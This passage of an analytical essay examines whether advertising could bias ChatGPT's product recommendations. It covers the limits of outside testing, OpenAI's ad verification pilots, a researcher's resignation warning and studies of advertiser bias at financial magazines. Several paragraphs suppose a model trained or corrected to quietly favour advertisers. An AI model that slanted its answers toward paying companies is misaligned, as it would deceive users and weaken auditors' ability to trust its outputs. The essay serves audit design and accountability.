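An outside tester has to wait for an ad to appear and can't choose which one. Research that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite found ads in 10% to 14% of sessions with product-recommendation queries. At those rates, collecting 1,560 shared ads would take about 11,000 to 16,000 sessions. Few of the ads would be for products with a known right answer, since the tester can't ask Northwind to advertise an overpriced copy of its kit.

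Testing through OpenAI's API, the interface for software developers, isn't a good substitute for testing on the ChatGPT website. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical queries to both, usually less than a fifth of a second apart. On average, the websites cited in the two replies overlapped by only 12%. The researchers couldn't confirm that the same model had written both replies, because the ChatGPT website doesn't show logged-out users which model it is using.

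Even a large outside test would leave three gaps:

- **The ad-sharing record.** An outsider can copy the visible ad into the website condition, but the record might also contain the landing page or other text the user never saw. A difference between the two conditions could then come from extra information, with no payment effect at all.
- **The instructions.** OpenAI could add directions to the system message when a user shares an ad. A test from outside might detect their effect but couldn't show what they say, or whether OpenAI meant them to help advertisers.
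- **The training.** If training had made the model favour companies that advertise, the preference could be present even when the question only names the company. It would raise the rate in all three conditions, and the subtraction would remove it.

The most important gap in the three-condition test is that it can miss bias from training, even when the operator runs it. One way to look for this bias is to compare answers about companies that advertise with answers about similar companies that don't. An insider could also inspect the training data and the criteria OpenAI used to reward answers.

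*OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users can't audit ChatGPT's answers for subtle changes in favour of a product without access to its training data or fine-tuning. This is slightly overstated, since outsiders can measure whether answers favour some products, though they would struggle to establish why. The center's proposals are better suited to finding and preventing the cause. It suggests that regulators require regular independent audits and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model.

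European law may give some researchers more access. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026. The designation brings independent audits, data access for researchers and duties to address risks such as harm to online shoppers. It is unclear whether that access will include the system messages, training criteria or ad-sharing records that a tester would need.

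### What OpenAI's October announcement offers

On October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced a new visual ad format and expanded measurement tools in *Building advertising for the way people use AI*. One section is titled "Building confidence in alignment with our Ads Principles". Those principles include answer independence, so a reader might expect some way to check it.

OpenAI is developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that check for advertisers whether their ads appear next to suitable content. An airline, for example, might want to know that its ad won't appear under a conversation about a plane crash. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Linking Visual Ads With ChatGPT Images* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the partners can assess how it applies its brand safety standards "in a controlled testing environment, without accessing private user conversations". The quoted description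 doesn't mention testing whether ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that the pilots are also at an early stage. IAS said the same day that it was already providing reports to a select group of advertisers. *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026) notes that IAS didn't state the trial's size or method, or its commercial arrangement with OpenAI. IAS also didn't explain whether it receives data from OpenAI, runs its own code or samples the places where ads appear.

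Still, the three-condition test needs a controlled environment without private conversations. The questions can be invented or taken from public collections, so privacy is no reason for OpenAI to refuse. It could let an outside tester insert test ads into the same kind of environment, share them with the answering model and read the exact record the model receives. The tester should preferably not work for advertisers. IAS's customers want suitable surroundings for their ads, and a frank answer about the delivery fee may not benefit them.

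### Zoë Hitzig's warning

A good test result applies only to the model and instructions in use when the test was run. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, doubts that OpenAI's promises will last. She resigned on February 9, 2026, the day the US ad test began, and explained why two days later in *The New York Times*, as Edwards (2026) reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*.

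Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises her view that AI models are expensive to run and ads bring in revenue. She objects to building an ad business on what people have told ChatGPT, including their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* reports her concern that this material creates a serious risk of manipulation. She also argues that the ad business gives OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules, and she compares its course with Facebook's. On this view, a company may weaken rules it sincerely believed in when its income comes to depend on doing so.

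In January, Sam Altman had already written that OpenAI would not accept money to influence ChatGPT's answers, according to The Hans India. Asad Awan's point that trust is OpenAI's core business is a real reply to Hitzig's argument, because the company could lose far more than it earned if users caught it selling ChatGPT's opinions. But this reply holds only if users can notice the change. They could not see a bias of a few points in any one conversation, since detecting a 5-point difference in the calculation above took 1,560 answers per condition.

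Some of OpenAI's other ad rules have loosened. In January it said that, during its test, ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, and its rules had changed four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. This doesn't necessarily break the January promise, which covered the test period and concerned which conversations could carry ads, not who could advertise. None of these changes concerned the answers, but they show that ad rules can change quickly as the business grows, which is part of what Hitzig predicted.

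### What happened at financial magazines

Publishers have made similar promises for much longer. In 1996, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* printed statements in which editors at several personal finance publications said advertisers had no influence over what they published. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, tested such claims using mutual fund recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in the magazines *Money*, *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney* and the newspapers *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

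Advertisers may be recommended more often than non-advertisers for reasons other than bias. *Money* published a yearly list of 100 recommended funds. On average, 84% of the fund companies that had spent over $1 million on ads in the magazine in the previous year had at least one fund on the list, against 7% of those that had bought none. But big advertisers run more funds, and the gap was smaller for individual funds. A fund's chance of inclusion was 3.0% if its company advertised heavily and 1.3% if its company didn't advertise. Better funds might also advertise more. Even *Consumer Reports*, which accepts no advertising, tended to recommend funds from companies that spent an above-average amount on ads.

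Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore estimated how much a company's advertising in one publication predicted favourable mentions there, after allowing for other explanations:

mention = α + γ × (advertising in that publication over the past year) + β × (other characteristics) + (effect of the fund's category and month) + error

The other characteristics included the fund's past returns, fees, size and independent rating, its company's total advertising, and mentions in the other publications. If advertising in a publication doesn't affect its recommendations, γ should be zero. It was clearly positive for favourable mentions in all three magazines. The researchers estimated that 8 or 9 of the 100 funds on *Money*'s list would have been different without this influence. The evidence that magazines spared their advertisers from negative mentions was weaker.

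The two newspapers showed no such pattern. Mutual funds provided 15% to 28% of the magazines' advertising revenue but less than 4% of the newspapers', so dependence on one industry plausibly explains the difference. This is mildly reassuring about ChatGPT, which has tens of thousands of advertisers. Few of them can be important enough to demand special treatment, although a whole industry might be.

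Reuter and Zitzewitz couldn't prove that the ads caused the recommendations, because nobody assigned advertising at random. They consider this the most likely explanation, partly because companies that started advertising in *Money* shortly before the list came out were more likely to appear on it. Readers seem to have lost little money as a result, since the favoured funds went on to earn about as much as those they had probably displaced. A magazine could therefore reward an advertiser without recommending an obviously worse fund. *Consumer Reports* was no better a guide despite its independence, as the US stock funds it recommended did slightly worse than the average for their category.

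The parallel with a chatbot is incomplete because a magazine editor knows who advertises, while ChatGPT's answering model doesn't see the ads unless a user shares one. Any influence would more likely come through the people who train and correct the model. An earlier study by Reuter of *Wine Spectator* suggests how this could happen unintentionally. The magazine said it rated wines in blind tastings, yet its advertisers' wines scored slightly higher relative to the ratings of a rival publication without ads. About half of the gap was associated with second tastings of some advertisers' wines. OpenAI could create a similar bias if its staff reviewed harsh answers when large advertisers complained, but not equally harsh answers about other companies. Even if each correction were accurate, the answers would favor advertisers overall. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this.

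The magazine study also suggests a way to look for a bias that the three-condition test would cancel out. A tester could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions every month, without mentioning any ad, and record which companies it recommends. When a company starts advertising, the tester would compare the change in its recommendation rate with that of similar companies that don't advertise. Outsiders could do this with the public chatbot, because researchers already collect data on the ads it shows. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. As in the magazine study, a company that starts advertising may also have launched a better product that month. A sudden rise for one company would therefore prove little, but better products alone would be unlikely to explain a similar rise across hundreds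 of new advertisers.
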